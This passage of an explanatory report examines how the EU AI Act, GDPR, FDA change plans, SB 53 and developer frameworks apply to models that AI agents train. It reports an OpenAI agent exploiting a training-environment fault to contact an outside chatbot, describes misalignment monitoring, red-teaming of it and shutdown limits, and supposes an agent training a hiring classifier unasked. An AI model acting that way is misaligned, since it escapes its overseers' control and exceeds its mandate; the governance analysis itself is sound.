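operations. One third of $10^{23}$ is about 3,000 times as much. The result hardly changes if the company works from the original figure. Google trained Gemma-3-4B on 4 trillion tokens, and at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{23}$$

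operations. A single H100 would have to run for three and a half years to reach a third of that.

Almost every sub-model that an agent trains during a task will therefore fall below the threshold, even if the training weakened its refusals. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a smaller modification complies, so it may be nobody's job to update the model's documentation. The company could then be running a sub-model that answers dangerous requests while the only official documentation describes a base model that refuses them.

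### When the sub-model's job makes it high-risk

The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems have no computing threshold. The strictest apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and Annex I covers products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices. A sub-model that drafts replies to support messages is in neither annex, so the company doesn't have to keep the logs that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the sub-model talks to customers directly, the company has to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI.

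If a sub-model trained by an agent ranks job applicants, it is part of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general-purpose chat system. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the model's weights. Schnurr finds it less clear how the Act applies when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but do the ranking themselves.

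The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

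The Act's rules don't apply to a system already in service when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. An agent that retrains an old recruitment model in 2028 could therefore bring the whole system under the Act, perhaps without anyone at the company realising.

### Which events to log, and for how long

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system might present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and they must support monitoring after release.

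The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly lists similar fields as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. The guide from aai-institute notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record and leaves companies to work this out from the system's risks and purpose. It suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that someone can reconstruct how a model was made.

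It is sensible to read Article 12 as requiring logs to record retraining, because retraining is one of the most obvious ways to modify a system. If a log showed every applicant the model had ranked, but not that an agent had replaced the model's weights in March, it would arguably fall short of the article. But Article 12 doesn't mention the agent's instruction or the checkpoints the agent rejected. The training data and methods belong in the system's technical documentation, which the provider has to keep for ten years.

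Companies can delete the logs themselves much sooner. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. If the company deletes them after six months and an applicant whom the model rejected in January complains in September, the logs of that decision will be gone. A company that wants to trace faults should keep its logs for longer than the minimum.

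### Who answers for a model that an agent trained

A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so it can't be the provider. The company is the provider of a recruitment system it built for its own use, and it probably could not escape the duties by showing that nobody there knew about the training run.

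A company that bought the system could become the provider if its agent fine-tunes the model inside it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. An auditor could use this help to test the sub-model for faults the original provider already knew about. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company should check the contract for such a clause before it lets an agent train anything.

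Schnurr sees a gap in the rules where an agent with broad access starts doing high-risk work by itself. For example, an agent asked to "help the personnel team" might train a classifier on past hiring decisions and start sorting applications with it. The rule on changed purposes is written for cases where somebody chose to use the system in a new way, and here nobody did. Schnurr asks for further guidance. Until it comes, the company would be unwise to assume that the high-risk rules don't apply to it.

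### Updates planned in advance

A change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification only if it comes after the system is on the market or in service and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe future retraining in the first assessment and carry it out later without a new one.

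Schnurr considers several changes to a recruitment system. Using it to assess existing employees for promotion, with new data and a new feature that analyses videos, would probably be a substantial modification. Retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because the data are of the same kind but the model's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Small shifts can add up when an agent retrains every week, so a good plan would limit both the change in each update and the total change since the original assessment.

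The United States has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans* in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on them for AI in December 2024. The plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device, describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

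If the company's sub-model looked for fractures in X-rays, an invented plan might run like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company could propose |
|---|---|
| Intended change | Retrain every three months on new images from the same types of scanner |
| Training protocol | Same base model, same method, images labelled by two radiologists |
| Test | 2,000 images that the agent has never seen |
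| Condition for release | Finds at least 95% of fractures, and does no worse than the old version in any age group |
| If a version fails | The old version stays in service, and the company investigates |

A parent agent could do the retraining under this plan, because the guidance allows automatic software updates. The agent couldn't teach the model to detect tumours, or add images from a new type of scanner, without a further submission. The plan also can't authorise the first version. If an agent trained the fracture model unasked, there would be no approved device for the plan to apply to.

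The FDA reviews the plan before any update happens, while under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems do their own assessment. A company that assesses its own plan has an incentive to write it broadly. A plan that says "The agent may retrain the model whenever this improves accuracy" would cover almost any change, and an auditor should question whether anyone could have properly assessed it.

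Even a careful plan covers only the system it was written for. In a hospital example from Schnurr, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update under the first system's approved plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what its scores mean, so the ward system may raise alarms too late even though nobody has changed it. A company whose sub-models use each other's outputs would have the same problem and would need to retest everything that depends on an updated model.

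### Personal data, California and the White House

Data-protection law has no size threshold either. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company needs a lawful basis for training on personal data, and the training has to be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The company has to show that the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. If it can't, a customer's request for deletion may extend to the model's weights. For the reply-drafter, this law already applies and probably matters more than the AI Act.

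California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, but the ten-hour run and Gemma's original training together come to about a thousandth of that threshold. Fine-tuning a much larger model wouldn't bring the company under the law, because the developer must itself have used more computing than the threshold.

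The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Other companies have no duties under the accord, however many models their agents train.

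### What the developers of frontier models have promised

The largest developers have their own rules, mostly for their most capable models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity. In further layers, a model reviews and an agent investigates, and people respond to what they find. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't monitoring such runs when the evaluation group METR began its testing, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

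If the ten-hour run took place inside OpenAI, the sub-model would be far too weak to meet this threshold. It would also fall outside the rule because parent agents train sub-models mainly by supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI would still be monitoring the parent agent, since it monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A reviewer could therefore see the agent submit the training job, but the rule does not require anyone to test the resulting model.

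OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

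Other companies could easily copy this for sub-models. If a review had been compulsory before the reply-drafter moved from staff use to the website, someone could have asked how it handled product recalls.

OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The stop happens on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. This would stop a parent agent, but a fine-tuning job the agent had already submitted might continue, because supervised training doesn't need further output from the agent. A company that wants a similar control should make sure it also stops training jobs.

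Deciding to halt can take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent used a fault in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. An agent could finish seven twenty-minute fine-tuning runs in that time.

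In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says it is working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk.

The developer commitments closest to covering agents that train models are about AI research in general. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes AI self-improvement one of three tracked categories of risk. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level in a category, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply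 with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, also lists self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control of a model. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set thresholds for models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research.

These thresholds measure how capable the parent agent is. They don't require a record of each model it trains, and a capable agent may train thousands of small ones without bringing the developer any closer to a threshold.

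### Rules that cover agents only by interpretation

None of the laws above has a provision written for models that agents train. Where these laws apply, they do so because they regulate a result, such as a modified system or personal data in a set of weights, regardless of who or what produced it.

| Rule | How it could apply to an agent-trained model |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The run passes the one-third threshold, which an agent's small training jobs won't |
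| AI Act, high-risk systems | By interpretation, if the retraining counts as a substantial modification or changes the system's purpose |
| FDA change plans | Automatic updates can be part of a plan; an agent's updates qualify only if they follow the approved protocol |
| Data-protection law | By interpretation, if the company is responsible for the data its agent uses |
| SB 53 | Only if the model itself is above the computing threshold |
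| OpenAI's monitoring | Through the parent agent, if that is a frontier model in use inside OpenAI |
| Developers' thresholds for AI research | Directly concerned with AI that improves AI, but not with individual sub-models |

A company can use documents it already has to write to remove much of the doubt. In the change plan for a high-risk system, it can name the agents that may retrain the system and set limits on what they may change. It can list model training as a purpose in its record of how it uses personal data, and agree in its contract with a supplier who updates the documentation after a small modification. An auditor could then compare the agent's training log with a written permission.
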